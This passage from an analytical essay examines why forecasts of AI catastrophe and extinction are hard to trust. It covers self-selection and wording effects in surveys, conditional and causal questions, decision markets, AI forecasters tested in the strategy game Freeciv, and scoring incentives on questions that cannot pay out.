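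| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe: superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe: AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI: superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI: AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The figure of 88 superforecasters is higher than the institute's own count of 80 participants. For 2100, the AI experts' median forecast is nearly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times for extinction. The experts' sample is also small, at about 30 people.

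The groups also disagreed about other dangers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance to human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The gap in percentage points was widest for AI and narrowest for nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, which suggests that part of the disagreement comes from how fragile people think the world is in general. If so, a group's estimate depends partly on the temperament of the people who join it.

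Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that after four months of discussion, with money offered for persuading others, neither group had changed the other's views much. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially, but less so if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, when they could not be proved wrong for decades. The people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were, an easy mistake for people who mostly talk to others who share their concern. Because the two groups still disagreed, a single median for all participants would have depended heavily on how many people the institute had recruited from each.

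#### Who joined and who stayed

About 42% of the experts who took part, across all fields, had attended a meeting of effective altruism, a movement that gives high priority to extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that a long forecasting tournament is a normal pastime for a superforecaster but a strange commitment for an academic. The academics who accept may therefore be unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone, which would raise the experts' median. The commenter also noted that the institute had trouble recruiting experts, and that 51% of those who joined dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

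The institute surveyed participants again after the tournament, and Hadshar's post gives the tournament forecasts of those who replied. Their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225% among 78 superforecasters, compared with 0.38% among all 88, and 2% among 21 AI experts, compared with 3% among all 29. Leaving out about a tenth of the superforecasters therefore lowered their median by about two-fifths. Since all these forecasts come from the tournament, the medians fell because people with higher forecasts were less likely to reply, not because anyone had changed their mind.

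Several participants complained about the quality of the answers, in comments that a reader collected under Hadshar's post. One had seen people give an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible because the later deadline includes the earlier one. Another forecaster had apparently estimated that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. A participant whom the organisers seemed to have counted as a superforecaster denied being one, and said that only about a third of the team joined the discussion. Others described fading effort, and one had spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast. However, one participant thought most of the best discussions came in the later stages. People with a grievance are more likely to comment, so the complaints don't show how common careless answers were.

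Careless answers probably make small risks look larger. If a careful forecaster would say 0.01%, a careless one can't go much lower but can easily write 1% or 5%. A few such answers have little effect on the median, but it can shift a lot if a third of the group makes little effort.

The institute's 2026 expert panel provides a rough check on the tournament's AI experts. At the same 10% threshold, the panel's median probabilities of an AI catastrophe were 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, less than half the tournament experts' medians. Experts may have become less worried as AI advanced enormously between the two forecasts, but the institute also asked different people, and the tournament's figures came from only 30 AI experts. The difference is therefore weak evidence that expert opinion changed.

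### Surveys of AI researchers

Large surveys can reach people who would never join a tournament. Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. They offered payment, sent many reminders and described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so that recipients couldn't easily decide whether to reply based on their views on extinction. About 15%, or 2,778 people, took part. In a 2025 defence of the survey's methods, Grace (*FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*) reports that 95% of those who answered any question reached the final page, and that people answered 96% of the ordinary questions they saw.

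The team then looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Most groups had responded at similar rates, with two exceptions. Women were about 66% as likely to take part as the average person invited, and the women who did reply expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to take part, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Their lower response rate therefore makes the published estimate of that risk slightly too low.

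Grace's best evidence comes from the respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Worry about extinction is very unlikely to have drawn them to the survey, yet their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, the same as the headline figure. This makes it unlikely that committed worriers produced that figure. It is weaker evidence that the figure reflects careful thought, because some of these respondents couldn't remember ever having thought about the subject.

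Selective response can distort the mean and the share of worried researchers more than the median. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. If these people were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be between 23% and 34%, which is much lower but still a large minority. Grace suggests testing for selection more directly by paying some people far more than the usual $50 and checking whether the extra respondents give different answers.

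In mid-2024, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers, without offering payment. They reported a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. About 5.3% finished it, compared with 14% for Grace's survey, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the people invited. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% who named malicious use and 9% who named misinformation.

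That result is compatible with the 5% median because the two questions measure different things. A researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all, because doing so assumes that researchers can predict the future and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. Grace replies that policy decisions rest on guesses about the future anyway, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. Both surveys are useful for learning how many researchers take the risk seriously, but neither can show that 5% is accurate.

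Opinion polls, such as the one Sandle reported on slowing or stopping advanced AI work, can also be skewed by who chooses to reply. If supporters of a slowdown were one and a half times as likely to reply as opponents, a poll would show 50% support when true support was 40%.

### What the wording does

The wording of a question can change the answer more than the choice of who is asked. Grace and colleagues gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5% for the general version, about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and also for a version limited to the next hundred years. It was 10% for a version that gave the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more probable than the outcome in general.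 Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

Journalists then reported only the extinction half of the definition. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a run of headlines in which researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Grace concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to extinction rather than to people surviving without power over their future, and that the share for extinction may be low.

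Answers about timing depend just as much on how the question is asked. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, the combined answer was 17 years away. When they instead gave researchers specific years and asked for the probability by each one, the answers implied that a 50% chance was 34 years away.

The largest effect comes from a Forecasting Research Institute survey of the public. One group gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and their median answer was 5%. Another group answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Their median was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. The second group had both a different format and the examples, so either could be responsible for the difference.

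Grace doubts that AI researchers are confused in this way. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% but felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and many researchers gave answers well above 5%. An institute employee, commenting on the tournament in a personal capacity, also expected its participants to be less affected than the public, because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Both arguments are reasonable, but they are predictions of what would happen if somebody ran the same test on experts. Even a tenfold drop would lower a 5% median to 0.5%, a bigger change than a twofold difference in response rates would probably cause.

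Earlier estimates can also pull answers towards them. The tournament's background material on AI risk listed seven previous forecasts and surveys, and according to a commenter under Hadshar's post, four of them gave exactly 5%. A sceptic drawn towards that figure would give a higher answer. One participant, who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others treated the highest published estimates, around 10%, as a limit that only a crank would exceed. Treating them that way would lower a worried person's answer.

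### Whether superforecasters are neutral

Experts select themselves partly by their beliefs about AI. There is some reason to treat superforecasters as the neutral group and their lower estimates as unbiased. Few of them have careers that depend on the importance of AI risk, few had attended effective altruism meetings, and they have records of accuracy that most experts lack.

But superforecasters were also selected, for their accuracy on questions that mostly resolved within two years. Over so short a period, governments usually survive and wars usually don't start, so people who expect little change tend to score well. That expectation may be sound in general or only over short periods, but it helps in a tournament of short-range questions either way. In a comment under Hadshar's post, a reader quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in 2022, as saying that many of the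 others suspected recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. The same suspicion would have helped them score well on most questions about new technology.

Superforecasters were chosen for a similar outlook, and they are a small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so they may share errors. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well overall on the tournament's 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, so the record so far doesn't favour either group.

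Other people with good forecasting records gave higher numbers, so skill at forecasting doesn't seem to lead everyone to the superforecasters' low estimates. Hadshar's post cites a Metaculus forecast of 3.99% for an AI failure that reduces the human population by more than 10% by 2100, nearly twice the superforecasters' 2.13% for a similar event. A commenter on the institute's announcement listed several forecasters and groups whom Alexander had singled out for strong results in his own contests, and said that most of them were more worried about AI than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the list was short and that its members often knew each other.

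A fairer comparison would need a third group. The commenter who thought the tournament's experts were unusually open to strange ideas proposed recruiting academics who work on unrelated subjects and whose time is about as valuable as the experts'. This group would also be partly self-selected, because most academics would decline to spend months debating human extinction.

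## Questions that depend on a condition which may never be met

Even a large and representative group of forecasters gains no track record from a question that the organiser has to cancel. Cancellation is a normal outcome for conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens first. AI policymakers want conditional forecasts because they need to know how the risk depends on things like the pace of progress or a treaty.

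### How cancellation works

On Metaculus, a conditional pair joins two yes-or-no questions, a parent and a child. Forecasters estimate the child's probability twice, once assuming the parent resolves as yes and once assuming it resolves as no. Suppose the parent is "Will it rain today?" and the child is "Will it rain tomorrow?" If it rains today, Metaculus annuls the "if no" forecast. If tomorrow is then dry, the "if yes" forecast resolves as no, and Metaculus scores it as usual. Conditional prediction markets work similarly, except that traders get their money back if the condition fails.

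Let q be the probability that the condition comes true. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes p and reports r adds (r − p)² to their expected penalty, but pays it only if the question survives. The expected cost of misreporting is therefore

q(r − p)².

An honest forecast still gives the best expected score, as long as the forecaster can't influence the condition. But if the condition has probability q of being met, the expected reward for careful work is only q times what it would be on an ordinary question, and the work takes just as long. Suppose ten hours of reading would move someone's forecast from 20% to a correct 30%. On an ordinary question, that improves the expected score by 0.01. If the condition has a 5% chance of being met, the improvement is 0.0005, and the forecaster would do better to spend the ten hours on a question that is sure to resolve. An organiser could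 multiply the prizes by 1/q, here by 20, at no extra expected cost, but forecasters would then be working for a large payment that they will probably never receive.

In a market the problem is worse, because traders also tie up their money. Suppose a contract costs 40 cents, a trader thinks it is worth 50 cents, and its condition has a 10% chance of being met within three years. The trader's expected profit is one cent, from a 10% chance of gaining 10 cents. The same 40 cents would earn about five cents over three years in a bank at 4% annual interest, so a trader seeking profit has no reason to correct the price.

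### Only one branch leaves a record

Metaculus introduced conditional pairs in *Predict P(A|B) & P(A|B’) With New Conditional Pairs*, where P(A|B) means the probability of A given B. In its example, forecasters gave a 56% chance that the market value of Alphabet, which owns Google, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025 if the search engine Bing reached 5% of the search market, and a 44% chance if it didn't. Only one of these forecasts could be scored, since only one of the conditions could occur, so there was no way to score the twelve-point gap between them, which a reader would most want to check.

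With enough pairs, Metaculus can test whether its conditional forecasts are calibrated on the branches that happened, but those are mostly the branches that were likely. If an organiser asks a hundred questions whose conditions each have a 5% chance, about five will get a score, and it would take about two thousand questions to produce a hundred scores. A good record on conditional questions therefore consists mainly of answers about unsurprising conditions, and gives little reason to trust a forecast that begins "if AI surpasses the best human researchers within two years".

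### Slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute used conditions of this kind in the May–June 2026 round of its expert panel, which was the ninth wave of the LEAP survey. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these median expert probabilities of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years:

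| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The forecast risk by 2050 or 2100 is five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, and the forecast risk by 2030 is more than twelve times higher. Both worried and unworried forecasters wrote that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

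The institute also asked about catastrophes of the same size from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of one by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was about 30%.

Before anyone can score a forecast that depends on a scenario, somebody must decide which scenario came true, and people can disagree about that. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey*, a post from November 2025 about an earlier wave, objects that the slow scenario already describes something close to human-level AI. It also quotes the question the institute used to measure each scenario's likelihood. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario was the best match. The institute reported that percentage as the scenario's probability, which is a different quantity.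 Someone who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" may put almost no probability on rapid progress being the majority's choice.

A precisely worded condition can remain unmet even after an event that most readers would count. The median expert in the ninth wave gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count, because Anthropic had already released them. If a question had been conditional on "a major government restricts a release", with the same definition, its condition would still have been unmet.

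### A condition that came true early

In one case, an apparently distant condition came true, so researchers can see what happened next. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if, by early 2026, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

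A person who gives a probability of 0.3% overall and 1.5% if the condition is met must think the condition unlikely. Their overall probability is an average of the probabilities with and without the condition, weighted by how likely they think each case is. If q is the probability they give the condition, 0.3% must be at least q × 1.5%, so q can be at most 20%. The medians of a group don't have to obey this rule, since they can come from different people. Most participants did expect that the condition wouldn't be met until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it already performed as well as the top virologists.

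If the experts meant their conditional answers, they should have raised their forecasts from 0.3% to about 1.5%, unless other news had reassured them. A later survey of different people gives some reason to doubt that experts raised theirs that much. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a slightly broader event, which also included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Their median forecast was still 0.3%.

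A possible reason comes from the same survey, whose participants also predicted the results of a randomized trial in which 153 novices tried to complete laboratory tasks used in reconstructing a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of those with access to AI would complete all three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those who had just the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. AI could match virologists on a test without making novices any better in the laboratory. If the experts in the first survey took the test result as a sign that novices would soon succeed, their 1.5% was a forecast for a different condition.

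After seeing the trial's results, the 65 people who answered again lowered their median slightly, to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the others succeeded in a future trial. That condition is closer to the danger, so the 0.7% is probably more trustworthy than the earlier 1.5%.

### Multiplying a chain of conditions

Forecasters sometimes break a catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities. The best-known example is Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*. Tamay (2018) opened it with *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, meaning a fall within any five years. A follow-up question is whether AI would be the cause of such a catastrophe. Another, by Tamay, is whether an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by 95% or more.

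| Question | About October 2024 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Will the population fall by at least 10% within five years, by 2100? | 30% | 35% |
| If so, will AI be the cause? | 37% | 25% |
| If AI is the cause, will the population fall by at least 95%? | 68% | 30% |
| Product of the three | 7.5% | 2.6% |

The product fell by almost two-thirds even though the first probability rose. Most of the drop comes from the question about how many would die, whose median was never stable. The median was 68% with 226 forecasters, but a slightly later copy, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), shows 45% with only 15 more forecasters, and answers spread from 13% to 86%. With opinions so far apart, a few new or revised forecasts can move the median a long way. Forecasters also have little reason to work on this question, because by the later figures its condition has only about a 9% chance (35% ×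 25%) of being met.

Multiplying the probabilities also multiplies their errors. If the right answer to each of the three questions is twice the later figure, the product should be eight times as high, or 21% instead of 2.6%. If each right answer is half the later figure, the product should be 0.33%. Independent errors of this size would partly cancel, typically leaving the product wrong by a factor of 2 to the power √3, or about 3.3. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because someone who underestimates how powerful AI will become will probably answer both questions about AI with probabilities that are too low.

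Multiplying medians can also give a different result from taking the median of each forecaster's own product, even if everyone answers every question. In an invented example, three forecasters give 40%, 20% and 10% to a catastrophe, and 5%, 40% and 20% respectively to AI being the cause. Both medians are 20%, so their product is 4%. The forecasters' own products are 2%, 8% and 2%, with a median of 2%. The problem is worse on Metaculus, because different people answer each question. The later figures come from 413, 468 and 304 forecasters.

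These problems may explain some of the contradictions readers have found. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares a 0.3% forecast of human extinction before 2100 with the 12.16% chance that the Ragnarök series implied at the time for a population fall of more than 95%. Weighting forecasters by their track records reduced the 12.16% to 3.66%, still about twelve times the extinction forecast.

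A 95% fall in population would usually leave survivors, so the two forecasts could both be right. But a 12.16% chance of such a fall and a 0.3% chance of extinction are consistent only if about one such fall in forty ends in extinction. On a separate Metaculus question, just 44 forecasters gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million, roughly 5% of its present size. At that rate, the series implied an extinction risk of 2.7%, nine times the direct forecast.

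The later numbers agree much better. Multiplying 2.6% by 22% gives a 0.6% chance of extinction through AI. The forecast on the direct question, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), was 1% for all causes around October 2025, with about 1,800 forecasters. But this agreement is a weak reason to trust either number, because it depends on the answer about how many would die, which had been more than twice as high a year earlier.

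Chains of conditional questions can still show where people disagree. Metaculus forecasters attribute a quarter of the risk of a large catastrophe to AI, close to the 30% that the median LEAP expert gave under slow progress and far from the 67% under rapid progress. People may therefore disagree about AI catastrophe partly because they disagree about how fast AI will advance, and new evidence on that comes out every month.

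### Seeing a treaty and signing one

Even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast can mislead a government about what to do. Imagine that the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, in the sense that powerful AI is either hard or easy to control. Governments can partly tell which world they are in, so they pass a treaty in 80% of dangerous worlds and only 20% of safe ones. The treaty halves the risk of an AI catastrophe in both. In a dangerous world it lowers the risk from 10% to 5%, and in a safe world from 1% to 0.5%. (All the figures are invented.)

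If forecasters learn only that a treaty passed, they should conclude that the world is dangerous with probability 80%. Their forecast given the treaty is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 4.1%.

If no treaty passes, the world is dangerous with probability 20%, and the forecast is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%.

Both forecasts are correct, but a reader who compares them will think the treaty increases the risk by almost half. To find the treaty's effect, the reader has to keep the mix of worlds at fifty-fifty. The average risk is then 2.75% if governments always pass the treaty and 5.5% if they never do.

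Statisticians write the chance of A if we observe B as P(A|B), and the chance of A if we make B happen as P(A|do(B)). Metaculus presented its conditional pairs as a step towards understanding the "impact" of events and policies, but the forecasts it collects are of the first kind. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight gives the example of traders betting on nuclear war, conditional on President Trump ordering a no-fly zone over Ukraine. They would allow for the danger of the no-fly zone itself. They would also reason that a president who gave such an order was probably inclined to take other risks, and the price would combine both considerations.

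Likewise, LEAP's fivefold difference doesn't mean that a government could cut the risk by four-fifths by slowing AI down. Progress might be slow because careful regulators held it back, and they would also make a catastrophe less likely in other ways. Or it might be slow because a war had destroyed the factories that make AI chips, and a world recovering from war could handle AI badly. The experts had to average over these possibilities, and nobody knows how they did it. The institute claims only that the scenarios help to "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress.

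A survey can come closer to the causal question by describing a scenario in more detail and then changing one part of it. The epidemic study did this with safeguards. It first told participants to assume that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. It then added protections against misuse of AI models and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA or RNA to screen customers and orders. The estimate fell to 0.4%. Since the danger is the same in both versions, the drop mostly reflects what the experts think the safeguards would do. No one will be able to check that opinion against an outcome, because at most one version can happen.

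### Letting markets choose the policy

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use conditional markets to advise decisions, and later called the idea futarchy when applied to government. A board deciding whether to fire its chief executive would open one market on the share price if the executive is fired and another on the share price if the executive stays. It would take the option with the higher price and refund every trade in the other market. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* objected in 2015 that such prices don't measure cause and effect.

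Dynomight argues that the problem remains even if the price alone determines the decision, so that no hidden motive can influence it, and gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (59% chance) or always lands tails (41% chance). The coin with the higher price when the markets close gets flipped, and each of its contracts pays $1 if it lands heads. Traders in the other coin get refunds.

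Coin A is the better choice given what everyone knows at the start. But suppose traders will discover the truth about coin B before the markets close. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, and early buyers will get their money back. If it always lands heads, they will collect $1. Someone who pays 90 cents for coin B therefore expects either a refund or a ten-cent profit, so the price climbs far above 60 cents.

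This happened when Bolton Bailey set up such a market with real traders. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson quotes a report by Dynomight that the traders bid coin B far above coin A, although everyone knew coin A was more likely to land heads.

Dynomight also proves that changing the payouts can't solve the problem in general, as long as the market refunds trades when the final price is too low. Two sets of beliefs can agree on how likely the market is to stay open and what happens if it does, but disagree on what would happen if it closed. Any payout rule gives both the same expected profit, because trades are refunded if the market closes. A trader would therefore pay the same price under either set of beliefs, even though the two imply different overall probabilities.

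Hanson accepts the coin example but calls the flaw minor. The bias arises only if new information arrives after traders set a price and before someone decides. Hanson suggests letting people with inside information trade, and announcing the timing of a decision just before making it, so that traders needn't fear that the decision will depend on later news. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the organiser can open a new market before each possible date, with "wait" as one of the options. In Bailey's experiment, prices were right by the time the market closed.

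A commenter on Dynomight's post defends the markets differently, using the example of treating cancer by cutting off the patient's left leg. If there is a 1% chance that tests will show this to be the best treatment, buying the contract early is nearly free, since traders will probably get a refund. The price will be too high, but only while the treatment seems unlikely to be chosen. Once further bidding might lead to the amputation, traders who think it a bad idea will sell. On this view, the prices are unreliable but the final choice may still be right. The commenter adds that a rich trader who wanted a bad option chosen might succeed, because contracts on rejected options never settle, so better-informed traders never win that trader's money.

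*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes work in which Othman and Sandholm showed that even a trader with no stake in a decision can have a reason to distort it. Suppose a government will adopt whichever of two AI safety policies has the higher forecast probability of a year without a serious incident. The market's forecasts are 85% for policy A and 50% for policy B, and it pays traders for improving the Brier score of the adopted policy's forecast. One trader knows that the true figures are 90% and 80%. If the trader corrects both forecasts, the government adopts A, and the trader's expected reward is (0.85 − 0.9)² = 0.0025. If the trader instead leaves A alone and raises B to 86%, the government adopts B, the worse policy, and the expected reward is (0.5 − 0.8)² − (0.86 − 0.8)² = 0.0864, about 35 times as much.

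#### Deciding by lottery

The standard repair, which *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) credits to Chen and colleagues, is to make the decision partly random. The government adopts the policy with the higher price most of the time, but always leaves the other some chance. It divides each reward by the probability of the policy it ends up adopting. If policy i has a probability f of adoption and the trader has improved its score by s, the expected reward is

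f × (s/f) = s.

The f cancels, so the trader gains nothing by changing which policy wins. In the example, correcting both prices now earns 0.0025 + 0.09 = 0.0925, while pushing B to 86% earns only 0.0864. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that traders don't need to know the exact rule, as long as they trust that every option has some chance of being chosen.

A lottery solves the treaty problem too. If governments tossed a coin to decide whether to pass the treaty, treaties would be equally common in dangerous and safe worlds, and accurate conditional forecasts would be 2.75% and 5.5%. Doctors randomize treatments in clinical trials for the same reason.

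Randomizing means that the government must sometimes adopt the policy it thinks is worse. It can make this rarer, but if that policy has a 1% chance of being chosen, the rewards for forecasts about it have to be a hundred times larger. A research funder could plausibly accept this for small grants, as could a regulator choosing which laboratories to inspect first. Governments seem unlikely to settle an AI treaty by lottery, and nobody can randomize whether AI progress is rapid. Hanson's other remedies also suit a company board better than a treaty, which depends on many governments and on what their intelligence agencies know. Letting insiders trade, for example, would mean letting officials bet using secret information.

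For questions about AI catastrophe, Dynomight is therefore right to advise creating more conditional markets and treating their prices like the results of observational studies, as one piece of evidence to read sceptically.

### AI forecasters and the strategy game

AI systems don't need a prize to spend effort on a question that will probably be cancelled, so they could remove the incentive problem. They are already good at ordinary questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

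AI systems' skill at conditional questions is less certain. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't entirely understand the concept. Experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still behind top superforecasters at these questions and would improve gradually. They expected a new benchmark to give a better measure within a few months. According to earlier research described in *The Illusion of What If* (2026), language models often go back to assuming the world as it is when a hypothetical premise conflicts with what they have learned.

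AI might also help with causal questions. A forecaster who wants to know the effect of a treaty could estimate the risk with and without it for each combination of other factors, such as whether AI is hard to control or whether the great powers are at war. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI system. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but of no studies on how well it works. The method would fail if the list left out a factor that influences both the treaty and the risk.

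The institute is testing these skills in Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which players build rival civilizations. As *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) explains, AI players start a game, and the researchers save it at a certain turn and turn its state into a written report. A language model reads the report and forecasts, for example, whether the Romans will have more money at turn 180 than at turn 60. The researchers can then reload the saved game, change one thing and play on to see what would have happened, which is impossible with real events.

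*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) reports pilot runs with two such changes, a switch of government to a republic and a gift of 500 gold. In a small test on the republic, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 either the real change or an empty "if" that altered nothing. The empty condition left the model's Brier score about the same, while the real one made it much worse. So the model misjudged what a republic would change rather than being confused by the word "if", and that is harder to fix than a misunderstanding of the question. However, the test covered only one older model and one intervention, and the pilots are not the final benchmark.

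Alexander argues that even if the real world is harder to forecast than a game, the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in both. That is possible, but *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls it uncertain whether results from simulated worlds carry over to real forecasting. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another benchmark built on Freeciv, warns that doing well in the game does not validate policy recommendations for human societies. A model that failed to predict the effect of a new government in Freeciv would be a poor guide to the effect of an AI treaty, but success in the game would not be enough to show that a model understood the real politics.

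## Questions that cannot pay out if the answer is yes

Forecasters have an incentive to answer zero on an extinction question, and a weaker incentive to answer too low on questions about smaller catastrophes. Even if Metaculus still published its scores after AI had killed a tenth of humanity, its users might no longer care about them.

### How far the answer falls

Let p be what a forecaster believes and r what they report. Suppose they give full weight to a score they receive after a no, and only a fraction w of that weight to a score they receive after a yes. The fraction allows for the chance that they or the platform won't survive, and for how little a score might mean to them afterwards. Under the Brier score, their expected penalty is then

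wp(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²,

which is smallest at

r = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

Any proper scoring rule gives the same result, because this forecaster has the same incentives as an ordinary forecaster who believes r. The forecaster does best to report w times the odds they believe, where the odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no.

| True belief | Best report if w = 0.5 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.01 | w = 0 |
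|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 50% | 33% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0% |

A reader sees only the reported forecast and has to guess w. A forecast of 1% corresponds to a belief of 1% if w is 1, 9% if w is 0.1, and about 50% if w is 0.01.

The same reasoning can push a forecast up if a forecaster gains less from a no than from a yes. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) quotes a forecaster from the top 1% of the platform CSET-Foretell, who was answering a question about antitrust suits against technology companies. The forecaster wrote that a yes would bring a lot of points, but that a no would probably take five years, and "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then".

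Sempere and Lawsen also found this fault in the scoring rule of another platform, Good Judgment Open. An early forecast counted in full if a yes closed the question quickly, but hardly at all if the question ran its full length. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves as no after a year. The early forecast with the best expected score was 74%, which is what the formula gives when the weight of a no, rather than a yes, is cut to 2/52.

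### What a market price can mean

In a prediction market on extinction, a "yes" contract never pays anyone, while a "no" contract pays $1 if anyone survives to collect. Traders who buy "no" lose their stake only if they are dead and can't use the money. If they had no other use for their money, they would buy "no" at any price below $1, and the price of "yes" would fall to zero even if they all thought extinction was likely.

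But money does have other uses. A trader who wants $1 in T years can also get it by putting 1/(1 + i)^T dollars in a bank today at interest rate i, and the bank, like the market, pays only if the world survives. If "yes" costs y, "no" costs 1 − y, and it beats the bank only if

1 − y < 1/(1 + i)^T.

At 4% interest, a dollar paid in four years is worth 85.5 cents today. Traders therefore have no reason to buy "no" unless "yes" costs more than 14.5 cents. They can't profit by holding "yes" to the end either, so the price can stay near 1% or near 14% whatever they believe the risk to be. The 14.5% limit rises to 32% for a ten-year contract and about 94% for one that ends in 2100.

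An exchange could remove this upward pressure by investing the stakes. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* considers a market that puts them in an index fund growing by 5% a year, which multiplies money by 131 in a century. A trader who also corrected a 5% mispricing would multiply their money by 138. If they instead used the same skill to find stocks that grew by 6% a year, they would multiply it by 339, so the market would still have trouble attracting good traders. On an extinction question, the downward pressure would also remain, and the price of "yes" would fall toward zero.

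Traders can partly avoid this problem by selling before the question resolves, but only if the evidence arrives gradually. In Astral Codex Ten's example, a trader pays 50 cents for a "yes" contract on whether the world will warm by at least two degrees between 2021 and 2121. If ten years of rapid warming raise the price to 80 cents, the trader can sell at a profit.

The price of an extinction contract could rise after a serious AI accident. But a buyer can profit only by reselling the contract, and whoever holds it at the deadline loses what they paid for it. If all traders reasoned this through, none would buy. The chance of resale supports the price only while traders expect others to keep buying.

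### Prices on real questions

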